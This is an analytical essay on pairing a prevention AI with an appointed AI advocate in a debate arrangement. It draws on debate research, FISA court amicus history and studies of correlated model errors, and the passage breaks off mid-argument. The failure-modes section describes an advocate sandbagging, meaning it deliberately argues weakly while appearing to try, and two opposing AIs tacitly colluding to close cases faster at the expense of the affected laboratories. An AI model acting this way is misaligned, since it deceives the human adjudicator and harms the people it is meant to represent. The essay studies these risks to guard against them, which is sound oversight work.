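# Collusion and shared blind spots between a prevention AI and its appointed AI liberty advocate

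## The advocate's job and the three ways it can fail

A liberty advocate is an AI system that argues against a proposed restriction on behalf of the people whose freedom it would limit. Its opponent is a prevention AI, a system with a mandate to prevent catastrophic harm, which proposes restrictions and argues for them. The adjudicator, a human or a panel of humans, hears both systems and decides. The arrangement resembles a courtroom, where two sides argue before someone who did not witness the events, but it draws more directly on a line of AI safety research known as debate.

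The advocate is useful only if it actually opposes the prevention AI. One developer may build both systems from the same base model (the large pretrained network that later tuning adapts), give them the same data and fund them from the same budget. Such an advocate could object to every request and still give the adjudicator almost no information.

### From request to decision

Suppose a prevention AI monitors orders placed with DNA-synthesis companies, which make DNA to a sequence the customer supplies. In this invented example, the AI files 1,000 requests in a year to suspend a laboratory's access. Of these, 800 are sound and 200 have a material flaw, meaning one that would lead an adjudicator who understood it to refuse or narrow the request. A typical flaw is defining a threat too broadly. For example, a request classifies any order that matches a stretch of a listed pathogen's genome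 as dangerous, although harmless relatives carry the same stretch, and a laboratory working on a vaccine loses its supply of DNA.

The prevention AI first files a written request specifying the laboratory, the restriction, its duration, the supporting evidence and the definition of the threat being applied. The advocate receives the same file and responds. It can dispute the evidence, challenge the definition, propose a milder measure (such as a check on each order instead of a suspension), argue that the burden on the laboratory outweighs a small risk, or concede. The prevention AI may reply. The adjudicator then approves, narrows or refuses the request.

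An adjudicator reading the files alone would face a thousand requests a year, about four every working day, and each depends on sequence comparisons and risk estimates that few officials could check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that once AI systems match or exceed people across many tasks, a human may be unable to judge efficiently whether a system behaved well, or even whether its justification holds up. A second system of similar ability can point to the flaws. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) likewise presents debate as a way to help a verifier with limited resources assess claims that it cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Debate helps because a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. An adjudicator who would never discover that harmless bacteria share a flagged sequence can ask a biologist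 about it in five minutes, once somebody has raised it.

### The debate proposal and what it assumes

The research idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who wanted a way to train systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two agents see a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks a winner. The contest is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each agent maximises its own chance of winning.

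Their worked example is a choice of holiday. One agent says Alaska, the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali until the first agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument, without a full list of what is relevant to Alaska and Bali, on the assumption that a strong opponent would have attacked any weaker point. An opponent's silence about a claim is therefore some evidence that the claim is sound, and an adjudicator who hears no complaint about a definition will tend to accept it.

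Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge limited to fast computation can check one system's answers to problems that have a short, checkable proof (the class NP). With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle problems in the apparently much larger class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length. They also ran a small experiment in which two programs saw a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. A classifier acting as judge saw only six pixels, chosen by the programs. It was right 88.9% of the time after a debate, compared with 59.4% when shown six random pixels. The higher figure depended on making the lying program name its false digit in advance. When it did not have to commit, the honest program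 won 74.4% of games. If any of this carries over to laboratory suspensions, it is a reason to hold the prevention AI to the definition it first filed.

The argument depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the 2018 paper treats as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Three of the conditions behind this claim matter most for an appointed advocate.

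One requirement is that the two systems have opposed rewards. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents whenever both seemed honest, but saw that this made the design worse. Without an independent definition of honesty to score against, the agents could collude on statements that sound consistent but are all false. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) observes that their 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum property only briefly and does not formalise or analyse the game. When an advocate is deployed, someone has to build opposed rewards into the institution's design, because giving one system the title of advocate does not create them.

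Another condition is comparable ability, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. The 2018 paper treats this as easy to arrange by running the same network, with the same weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour), on both sides. But the opponent must also be able to find the flaw, and this can conflict with the need for equal ability. Two copies of one network are equally strong, but they very likely overlook the same things. An advocate from another developer may catch different things and be the weaker arguer. If the appointing body requires only equal ability, it will probably end up with a copy of the prevention AI.

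All of this assumes that the adjudicator will recognise a good point, which is doubtful. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative rhetoric moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it.

An appointed advocate also differs from the 2018 design. Debate was a training method in which agents learn from many judged debates, after which a system can answer questions without holding one. The advocate argues live on each request and may never have had such training. The 2018 debaters also choose what to argue for, and Irving and colleagues count it as an advantage that the game rewards no one for fooling the judge. The advocate, however, is assigned a side. If it must always object, it can only pad its filings or mislead on the 800 sound requests, so a sensible appointment allows it to concede.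 But it could then concede on the other 200 as well.

Part of the advocate's case also concerns value, such as how much research freedom is worth giving up for a small reduction in risk. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions involving value judgements from their argument, and they confine it to settings where a few mistakes can do only limited damage. Wrongly suspending one laboratory for a month might meet that condition, but wrongly refusing a suspension that would have stopped an outbreak does not. The theory of debate therefore supports the advocate most on questions such as whether a definition catches harmless sequences, and least on whether a reduction in risk justifies the loss of freedom.

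### One weak objection, three causes

No public account describes a working pair of this kind, and no published experiment has tested one. The evidence comes from related settings where models answered multiple-choice questions, rated résumés, argued over detective stories and moral dilemmas, underperformed because researchers had trained them to, or set prices in simulated markets.

One of the 200 flawed requests contains an overbroad definition. Suppose the advocate files two paragraphs on how delays harm research in general and never mentions the definition. Why would the advocate leave it out?

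The advocate may have missed the flaw. Perhaps both systems learned what a dangerous sequence is from the same screening guidance, and the guidance was too broad. Two systems have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict, and they have a shared blind spot when both fail to notice the same kind of flaw. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found such overlap across hundreds of models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that it grows with capability. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use the term "false consensus" for agreement that designers take as a sign that the answer is right, even though the agents are not independent because they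 share a base model or training history. The report also describes conformity, in which an agent drifts towards a position that others have already stated. An advocate that reads the prevention AI's file before analysing the order for itself runs that risk even if its lineage (its training data, base model, teacher models, developer and later tuning) is quite separate.

Both systems can also miss a flaw because it is too hard to find. Buhl and colleagues discuss obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can locate with any feasible amount of computation. An advocate of a different lineage could plausibly remedy a shared blind spot, but it may not help at all against an obfuscated argument.

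The advocate may instead have found the flaw but argued it badly or left it out. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations. An advocate that sandbags deliberately argues its assigned side less well than it could while appearing to try. The motive need not be unusual. Buhl and colleagues worry about debaters that avoid certain good counterarguments during training so that training does not reinforce them. Holland and colleagues show in a formal model of debate that an agent can keep its task performance above a required level while choosing among the acceptable statements to serve another objective. By the same logic, an advocate could meet a quota of successful objections and say nothing untrue, yet leave out the points that matter most to the laboratories.

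It is hard to say how often a system would do this unprompted, because much of the experimental work uses stand-ins. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), for example, studies models trained to underperform unless a password appears in the prompt, and describes them as an imperfect proxy for strategic underperformance. Weak advocacy can also arise without any strategy. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side of a moral dilemma each model consistently favoured and then had it argue both. The models persuaded an AI judge more often when arguing for the side they favoured, although a separate AI rater preferred their arguments for the other side. An advocate tuned towards caution might therefore lose cases it could have won, even if its arguments were well written. Whether this counts as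 sandbagging depends on whether the advocate could have made a stronger case.

The remaining possibility is tacit collusion, in which the two supposed opponents restrain themselves without any agreement or message between them, because restraint benefits each. Suppose the operators score both systems partly on how quickly cases close. The advocate stops attacking definitions, which take weeks to resolve, and the prevention AI stops contesting the advocate's estimates of the losses a suspension causes. Both score better than they would if they fought openly. The nearest evidence comes from commerce, where *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports language-model agents sustaining prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. Reid and colleagues point out that tacit coordination can occur with no detectable communication, so monitoring the channel between the agents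 would not catch it. They add that the organisations running the agents typically benefit, while consumers bear the cost. In the DNA case, the losses would fall on the laboratories, which take no part in the exchange between the two systems.

The adjudicator cannot tell from the filing which of these histories occurred, and may not suspect that anything is wrong. The rate of objection doesn't show whether the advocate is doing its job. Since 800 of the 1,000 requests are sound, an advocate that conceded every request would be right 80% of the time. An advocate that objected to every request would cover all 200 flawed ones, but those objections would be hard to pick out among the 800 against requests that deserved approval. Unlike in this invented docket, nobody knows which requests are flawed in a real one.

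The three causes differ in what would have changed the outcome, so they call for different experiments and different repairs. "Notice" and "hold back" need not imply an inner life here. An advocate has noticed a flaw if some way of asking, or some change in its rewards, gets it to state the flaw. If nothing does, and a human team given the same file finds the flaw readily, the advocate has a blind spot, and more incentive to fight will not help. If the advocate can state the flaw but leaves it out whichever opponent it faces, the problem is sandbagging, and replacing the prevention AI will not help. Under tacit collusion, the advocate's restraint depends on the pairing and the payoffs, so it should weaken when the advocate meets an unfamiliar opponent or when the rewards become strictly opposed. A weak record can also have more than one cause. An advocate might miss the flaw in one file and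 withhold it in the next, and a test that rules out a blind spot does not rule out sandbagging or collusion.

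## Who appoints, pays and can replace the advocate

Somebody has to choose the liberty advocate, pay for it, and decide which requests it reviews, how much of each file it reads and whether it can appeal when it loses. Somebody can also retrain it or replace it with a different product. If the agency that runs the prevention AI holds all these powers, it can weaken the advocate's opposition without making the advocate less capable. For instance, it might send the advocate 900 routine suspensions and withhold the 100 that rest on a new definition of a threat.

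Courts that hear secret evidence have had to settle most of these terms for human lawyers. The closest precedent is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, where the government asks to intrude on someone to prevent harm, much as a prevention AI would. Congress set up the court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) to rule on government requests to monitor foreign powers and their agents. Its eleven federal judges usually hear only from the government, and the people under surveillance rarely learn of it. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, by Patel and Koreh, reports that the court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012. The court's defenders answer that judges often made the government revise a request before approving it.

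### Special advocate or friend of the court

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, with the court's approval. Critics blamed the court's one-sided hearings. Several bills then proposed a special advocate, who would run an independent office and oppose the government in court. The advocate's proposed powers varied by bill and included intervening in pending cases, demanding evidence, asking the court to reconsider old orders and appealing.

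Two objections weakened the idea. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service warned that giving such an advocate a right of appeal could breach the Constitution. Its later report, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, explains why. An appointed advocate has suffered no injury, but anyone who appeals in a federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the other side caused and that a ruling could put right.

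A government lawyer who appears alone before a judge has a heightened duty of candour and must disclose even facts that hurt the government's case. Judge John Bates, a former presiding judge of the court, expected officials to tell the court less if an independent adversary would also hear what they said.

In 2015 Congress settled for amici curiae ("friends of the court"), outside lawyers and technical experts who assist the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The USA Freedom Act required the court to appoint one from a designated pool whenever a request raised a novel or significant question of law, unless the court found an appointment "not appropriate". The judges choose the pool themselves.

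| Term of the office | Special advocate (bills of 2013) | Amici (Act of 2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into cases | Could intervene; one bill covered any government application | Only when a judge makes an appointment |
| Evidence | Some power to demand it | What the judge considers relevant, within the limits of national security |
| Standing | The government's opponent, with an independent office | The court's assistant, not a party |
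| Appeal | Yes, in several bills | No; only the government can appeal |

The effects of the last row build up over time. A higher court can correct a mistaken ruling against the government, but a mistaken ruling in its favor becomes precedent that later judges follow. Patel and Koreh found that many cases raised issues the courts had already ruled on, and that amici had trouble persuading judges that their earlier rulings were wrong. In the DNA example, a mistaken approval would become the accepted definition of a dangerous sequence, without the review that a mistaken refusal would get. Standing is a rule for federal courts, however, so an agency that sets up its own appeal panel can let the advocate use it.

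### Five years of appointments

Patel and Koreh (2021) asked whether judges had appointed amici in all the critical cases, and whether the amici made judges less likely to endorse the government's position. They worked from court decisions, annual reports and the few public briefs. They counted 17 appointments of ten people between 2015 and 2020, in 13 cases before the surveillance court and its court of review. They could read decisions in nine of those cases and briefs in six. They wrote openly from the standpoint of people who wanted the courts reformed. Because the docket is secret, no outsider knows how many cases should have had an amicus but didn't.

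Some novel or significant cases certainly went without an advocate. In June 2015 the government asked to continue bulk collection for 180 days, although the old legal authority had expired shortly before Congress passed the new Act. Judge Dennis Saylor accepted that the question was novel or significant, but he appointed no advocate because he thought the question had only one reasonable answer. He suggested in a footnote that expense or delay could also make an appointment inappropriate. Patel and Koreh object that he confused "not appropriate" with "not necessary", when Congress had already decided which cases needed an advocate.

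A judge who reasons like Saylor has to settle the question before deciding whether anyone should argue the other side. The same practice would be dangerous for laboratory suspensions. A request with an overbroad definition looks simple to anyone who shares that definition, so an agency that skipped the advocate for simple requests would skip it for the ones where a shared blind spot does the most harm. Saylor's footnote also shows how payment can limit an advocate's access to cases. If the agency pays for each appearance from its own budget, it has a respectable reason to do without the advocate.

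When amici did appear, they mostly lost, and their clearest gain took three years. In the 2015 review of Section 702, a programme that collects foreigners' communications abroad without an individual order for each target, the amicus argued that the FBI should record its foreign-intelligence reason for searching the collected communications for information about Americans. The court adopted a version of this requirement in 2018, after flagrant FBI abuses came to light. Patel and Koreh observe that judges gave little weight to civil-liberties risks until they saw evidence of abuse, which the government usually held.

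This record doesn't show that the amici argued badly, because judges may have deferred to the government however good the briefs were. Patel and Koreh had too few briefs to tell which explanation was right. Counting wins also misses a few cases in which the government withdrew or changed its request as soon as the court said it was considering an amicus. The prospect of an opponent had some effect in those cases. That effect presumably depends on the government expecting serious opposition, and an agency that bought the advocate from its own supplier might not expect it.

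Another worry was that the pool leaned heavily towards lawyers who had held senior national-security or prosecution posts in government. In 2020 the court appointed David Kris to assess FBI reforms, after an inspector general had found serious misrepresentations in requests to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Kris had been a senior Justice Department lawyer when the government approved key NSA programmes, and he had defended them before Congress. Former officials probably start by assuming that most of this surveillance is lawful, and many civil-liberties lawyers don't share that assumption. Patel and Koreh do not suggest that former officials serve badly as amici. But the amici and the government may share blind spots, as both sides in the DNA case would if they had learned from the same screening guidance.

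Judges, not the government, picked these amici, but the law required people eligible for access to classified material, and former officials were the easiest to find. Taking the appointment away from the prevention AI's operator is therefore not enough if the eligibility requirements still favour candidates close to the operator.

### Changes in 2024 and the lapse of 2026

Under the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), the court must now appoint at least one amicus when it reviews the rules for Section 702, unless it finds this inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. It must also rule within 60 days, except in extraordinary circumstances. A deadline stops an advocate from winning by delay, but it also limits how much of a large file the advocate can examine.

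The Act requires the court to choose, as far as practicable, somebody with expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection. An amendment in the Congressional Record (2024) would have required at least one amicus with expertise in privacy and civil liberties, unless the court found that inappropriate. Congress did not adopt that wording. Few people learn intelligence collection outside the agencies that do it, so requiring both kinds of expertise probably favours former officials even more. An appointing body that asked for proven experience in pathogen screening would likewise favour the developer of the prevention AI.

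Section 702 then lapsed on 12 June 2026, along with the rest of FISA's Title VII. Existing orders run until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). After that, the government must generally apply for an order on each target, and the court hears only from the government on those applications. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the current authorisation lasts until March 2027. Congress had not renewed the programme as of 20 November 2026, though Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, described a push by two senior Democrats to renew it before the new Congress sits.

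The clause on amici is in a different part of FISA, so it survives. But unless Section 702 is renewed, the court will have no new rules under it to review, and the 2024 duty will have nothing to apply to. The older duty to appoint an amicus on novel or significant questions remains, but Patel and Koreh found no public decision in which the court had appointed one on an application to monitor an individual. If a liberty advocate may take part only when the agency files a "suspension", the agency can avoid the advocate by placing "temporary holds" on orders instead. The appointing body would do better to base the advocate's right to take part on how the agency's action affects the laboratory.

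The government also has a lot of influence over what outsiders learn about the court's work. The court ruled on Section 702 in March 2026 and, according to American press reports, found fault with the way the FBI searched Americans' messages. The director of national intelligence and the attorney general had until 13 September to publish the opinion or a summary. By 27 October they had published neither, IBTimes UK reports. Both officials belong to the government, whose conduct the court was judging. Similarly, if the prevention AI's operator keeps the only archive of requests and objections, nobody else can check whether the advocate is doing its job.

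### Contact with the people affected

An amicus assists the court and has no client. Special advocates in Britain and Canada come closer to representing the person affected. Under Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission Act 1997, a government law officer can appoint a special advocate to represent a person excluded from a secret hearing. The advocate has security clearance and sees the secret evidence, but afterwards generally cannot discuss the case with that person without the commission's permission. In Canadian immigration cases, a judge appoints the special advocate from a list kept by the justice minister, and the advocate needs the judge's permission to discuss the case with the person after seeing the secret evidence. By law, the minister must also give special advocates adequate support and resources, and therefore decides what is adequate.

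The limits on contact would matter even more for an AI advocate. A laboratory could explain in one sentence that its flagged sequence also occurs in harmless bacteria. An advocate that cannot ask the laboratory has to find this out from the file, which the prevention AI wrote, or from its training data, which may be the same as the prevention AI's. British special advocates can speak freely with the person before they see the secret evidence. An AI advocate could likewise question the laboratory before opening the restricted part of the file.

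### One developer on both sides

In 2013 the legal scholar Orin Kerr suggested letting an oversight section of the Justice Department oppose applications to the surveillance court, which the same department files. Another scholar, Steve Vladeck, preferred private lawyers. Patel and Koreh report that he saw inherent difficulties in expecting government lawyers to criticise the government's position zealously during an ongoing case. A developer that supplies both the prevention AI and the liberty advocate would be in the same position as the department under Kerr's proposal.

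In the DNA case, the screening agency would buy both the prevention AI and the advocate from the same developer. Each time the advocate objected successfully, the agency would see that the developer's other product had made a mistake. A developer hoping to renew both contracts would have little reason to make the advocate better at catching these mistakes.

The same safety policy would probably also govern both systems. Suppose the developer trains all its models to avoid detailed discussion of pathogen genomes. The prevention AI can still report that a sequence matches a listed pathogen, but the advocate has the harder job of explaining why the match is harmless, and the policy may stop it from giving the details that would convince a biologist.

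The developer also has a single reputation to protect. Its name will be in the news if the advocate defeats a suspension and an outbreak follows, but hardly anyone will connect it with a year's delay to a vaccine caused by an unnecessary suspension. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer an advocate that gives way in doubtful cases, even if none of its staff intends to weaken the opposition. These are predictions from incentives, which would remain even if the two systems were scored perfectly.

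The sharpest difference between an AI advocate and a human one is that a developer can retrain the AI. The surveillance court can decline to call on an amicus, and John Cline, a defence lawyer, resigned from the pool after more than two years without a single case. But the court could not change how he would have argued. Retraining can change an AI advocate's arguments overnight, for every pending request at once. This can even happen by accident, because a general update that makes all the developer's models more cautious will alter the advocate too.

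There are serious arguments for having one developer build both systems. The files may describe how to make a pathogen, and every additional company with access could leak them. The developer of the prevention AI already has clearance and secure machines, and it knows how its own system tends to fail. Bates's argument about candour also supports using one developer, since a developer may be franker with a colleague's system than with a competitor's.

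Experience with the surveillance court supports only part of this. An insider's background did not guarantee access. Amy Jeffress, a former Justice Department prosecutor and national-security official, served as amicus in the 2015 review of Section 702. The court's order determined what she saw, which included the government's submissions and a briefing from the judge, but not an earlier set of FBI procedures that bore on her analysis. Outsiders can also qualify to see secret material, and Patel and Koreh point out that the government has granted security clearances to private defence lawyers in the Guantánamo cases.

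The need to handle files securely is a stronger reason to keep them inside the agency than to avoid another developer's model. The agency could run that model on its own machines, with no connection to the developer. The developer would have to hand over the model's weights, and some developers will refuse. The agency could then choose a model whose weights are public, though it might argue less well than the prevention AI.

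The reply is weakest on candour. The misrepresentations in the Carter Page requests occurred in hearings where the government appeared alone, which is where Bates expected the fullest disclosure. Lee, a Republican senator, concluded from the case during the 2024 debate that misrepresentation can happen in a courtroom without an adversary. He was arguing for stronger amici, a proposal that he said 77 senators had backed in 2020. The case shows that hearing the government alone doesn't guarantee candour, though it doesn't prove that an opponent would have caught the errors.

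The developer's knowledge of its own system's failures is still an advantage, but the appointing body can ask for that knowledge without buying the advocate from the same company. It can require the developer to disclose its test results and known faults to the adjudicator and to whichever system serves as advocate.

Some appointing bodies will still have to use the same developer for both systems, because no other company has a capable enough model or because the agency has already signed the contract. In that case, the adjudicating body or a separate public office can at least select the advocate and pay for it from a budget that the agency cannot cut during the term. An association of laboratories would have a stronger motive to choose an advocate that opposes the prevention AI, but it might choose one that objects to everything. The contract can fix the version of the model, require notice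 and consent before any update, and keep the old version available for comparison. It can also forbid the agency to end the advocate's term because of the cases it wins. These measures don't remove a blind spot that both systems learned in training, so a requirement for technical diversity is also needed.

Rules on independence need to cover tools as well as people. The court of review already has a rule against conflicts of interest among amici. Patel and Koreh would extend such rules to exclude anyone who had approved, carried out or defended the programme at issue. That would screen people by their past work, but not the AI tools they use. Suppose the appointing body hires an outside firm to audit the advocate, and the firm has no financial tie to the developer of the advocate and the prevention AI. With 1,000 files to read, its staff may well give them to an AI system for a first pass.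 If that system comes from the same developer, the firm can pass every test of ownership, fees and past employment while its tool overlooks the same flaws as the advocate and the prevention AI. The rules should therefore make auditors disclose which models they use and what those models were made from, and bar them from relying on a model from the developer they are auditing.

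## Measuring whether the two systems miss the same flaws

Suppose the screening agency in the DNA example tests a candidate advocate on a large collection of flawed requests, and the advocate misses 20% of the flaws. The agency expects 200 flawed requests next year, so it predicts that 40 of them will get past the advocate. That prediction holds only if the advocate's errors are independent of the prevention AI's. In each of the 200 requests the prevention AI has already made a mistake, so the figure the agency needs is the conditional miss rate, the share of the prevention AI's own errors that the advocate also fails to notice. If that rate is 60%, 120 flawed requests get through. (Both totals assume that the adjudicator acts on every flaw the advocate raises and finds no others.)

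The same advocate can miss 20% of all the flaws in a collection and 60% of the flaws in requests the prevention AI would have filed. Suppose the collection held 1,000 flaws from old drafts, other agencies' files and training manuals. The prevention AI would have noticed 800 of them and never filed those requests, but it would have filed the requests with the other 200. The advocate misses 80 of the 800 and 120 of the 200, which is 200 of the 1,000 overall. Of the 800 flaws it catches, 720 would never have reached the adjudicator.

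Choosing by overall accuracy can therefore lead the agency to appoint the wrong advocate. A rival candidate might miss 30% of the collection but only 35% of the prevention AI's errors. It would let 70 flawed requests through instead of 120, but the agency would reject it because its overall accuracy is lower.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, reaches the same conclusion from a mathematical model of AI systems that check each other's work. A checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the errors made by the system it checks, so Han argues for testing it on that system's errors rather than on synthetic errors or another system's. Han tested the model only on simulated data.

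### Three measures of shared error

Published studies seldom report a conditional miss rate. They use related measures, which an appointing body needs to be able to read.

Agreement when both err is how often two models give the same wrong answer on cases they both get wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

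Error correlation is the correlation between two lists of scores, one for each system, in which a case scores 1 if the system is wrong and 0 if it is right. A correlation of 0 means the errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 means both systems fail on exactly the same cases. When both systems have the same overall error rate *e* and their errors have correlation *r*, the conditional miss rate is *e* + *r*(1 − *e*). In the collection of 1,000 flaws, both systems had an error rate of 0.2, so a conditional miss rate of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

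The third measure is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Its formula is:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On each question, the two models' agreement is the sum, over the options, of the product of the probabilities they give that option. Observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would reach. If every question has *n* options, and the models on average give the right one probabilities *a* and *b*, chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*n* − 1). A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a negative value means they agree less.

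For a small example, let both systems choose one of four verdicts (approve, shorten, narrow or refuse) on ten requests. Each is fully confident every time and right on eight. Chance agreement is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65. The results depend on where the two errors fall:

| Where the two systems err | Agreement when both err | Error correlation | CAPA | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
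| Same two requests, same wrong verdicts | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Same two requests, different wrong verdicts | 0% | 1.00 | 0.42 | 100% |
| One request in common, same wrong verdict | 100% | 0.38 | 0.42 | 50% |
| No request in common | None to count | −0.25 | −0.15 | 0% |

The two middle rows have the same CAPA, although in one the advocate is wrong in every case the prevention AI gets wrong, and in the other it is wrong in only half of them. CAPA does reflect whether the two systems are wrong in the same way. This matters to an adjudicator because systems that are wrong in different ways disagree, which gives the adjudicator a reason to look more closely. CAPA and error correlation are useful for comparing candidates before the prevention AI has a record of confirmed errors. Once that record exists, the appointing body can measure the conditional miss rate directly.

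### How far current models overlap

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. The 60% on Helm leaves out every question that only one of the two models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a second model fails when the first one does. It matches the conditional miss rate in the DNA example only by coincidence.

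Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or a base architecture. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, each of these factors raised agreement by about seven percentage points. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

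Goel and colleagues used CAPA to show that models' errors overlap more as the models become more capable. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions and compared only models from different developers within each band. In a separate experiment, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This bias could affect an adjudicator who asks an AI system to summarise the two filings, because a summariser that resembles the prevention AI may overrate the prevention AI's case.

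Both studies rely on models from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern has continued. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on judging which of two answers is better. Leading models from different developers had a mean error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. If the DNA pair had a correlation of 0.42 and each system erred 20% of the time, the advocate would miss about 54% of the prevention AI's errors, or 107 of the 200. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these rates on restriction requests.

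Forecasting is closer to the prevention AI's work, which includes estimating how likely an outbreak is. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77, and individual pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The mean correlation barely changed, rising to 0.78.

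That figure probably exaggerates how much the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome scored as 1 or 0, so all three models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If two forecasters predicted coin tosses by guessing numbers close to 50%, each with independent random variation of about ten points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.96 even though their guesses were unrelated. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but takes that range from earlier research on crowds rather than from people answering the same questions. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a common bias. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If a prevention AI and its advocate both overestimated the chance of an outbreak in this way, the advocate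 would not challenge the estimate.

Appointing more advocates can catch more flaws, but not those that no available model can detect. Suppose no available model can detect 80 of the 200 flaws, and each advocate independently misses a third of the other 120. One advocate lets 120 flawed requests through, two let through about 93, and three about 84, but no number of advocates can bring the total below 80.

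Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found signs of such a floor among 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. There was no discrepancy with two models, but it grew as Chen added more. Chen also proves that for three or more systems, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail together. The error rates and the correlation are enough for a single prevention AI and a single advocate, but once the agency adds another advocate or an AI auditor, it has to count the joint failures directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges that carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine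 were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

Chen's other result casts doubt on how well the multiple-choice studies apply to an advocate's work. When models answered 79 graduate-level science questions with answer options, there was almost no question that they all got wrong. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, there were ten. Average accuracy also fell from 66% to 51%, so some of the change came from the questions being harder, and a panel of five AI judges graded the free answers. Even so, an advocate writes objections without a list of options, so multiple-choice scores may make joint failure look rarer than it would be in its work.

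*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the advocate's job. Song used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that, according to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different developer's model found 56.7%. The gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one, because two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song also discarded one set of same-model reviews because its origin was uncertain, and could not fully verify the others. By Han's argument, planted errors may also be easier for a second system to notice than mistakes the first system makes by itself.

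None of these studies covers the liberty part of the advocate's case. Researchers can count mistakes on exam questions, forecasts and planted errors because these have right answers, but there is no right answer to whether a small reduction in risk justifies a month without DNA. If both systems give too little weight to research freedom, none of these measures will count it as an error.

### Why discussion leaves a shared misconception in place

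*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that exchanging filings would expose a mistake both systems start with. In the setting it studies, several models answer a question, read all the answers, including their own, and answer again. Each model behaves as if it first infers an underlying concept from what it has read and then answers according to that concept. Its support for a concept after a round is proportional to its support from reading the question alone, multiplied by the probability of each earlier answer if the concept were true.

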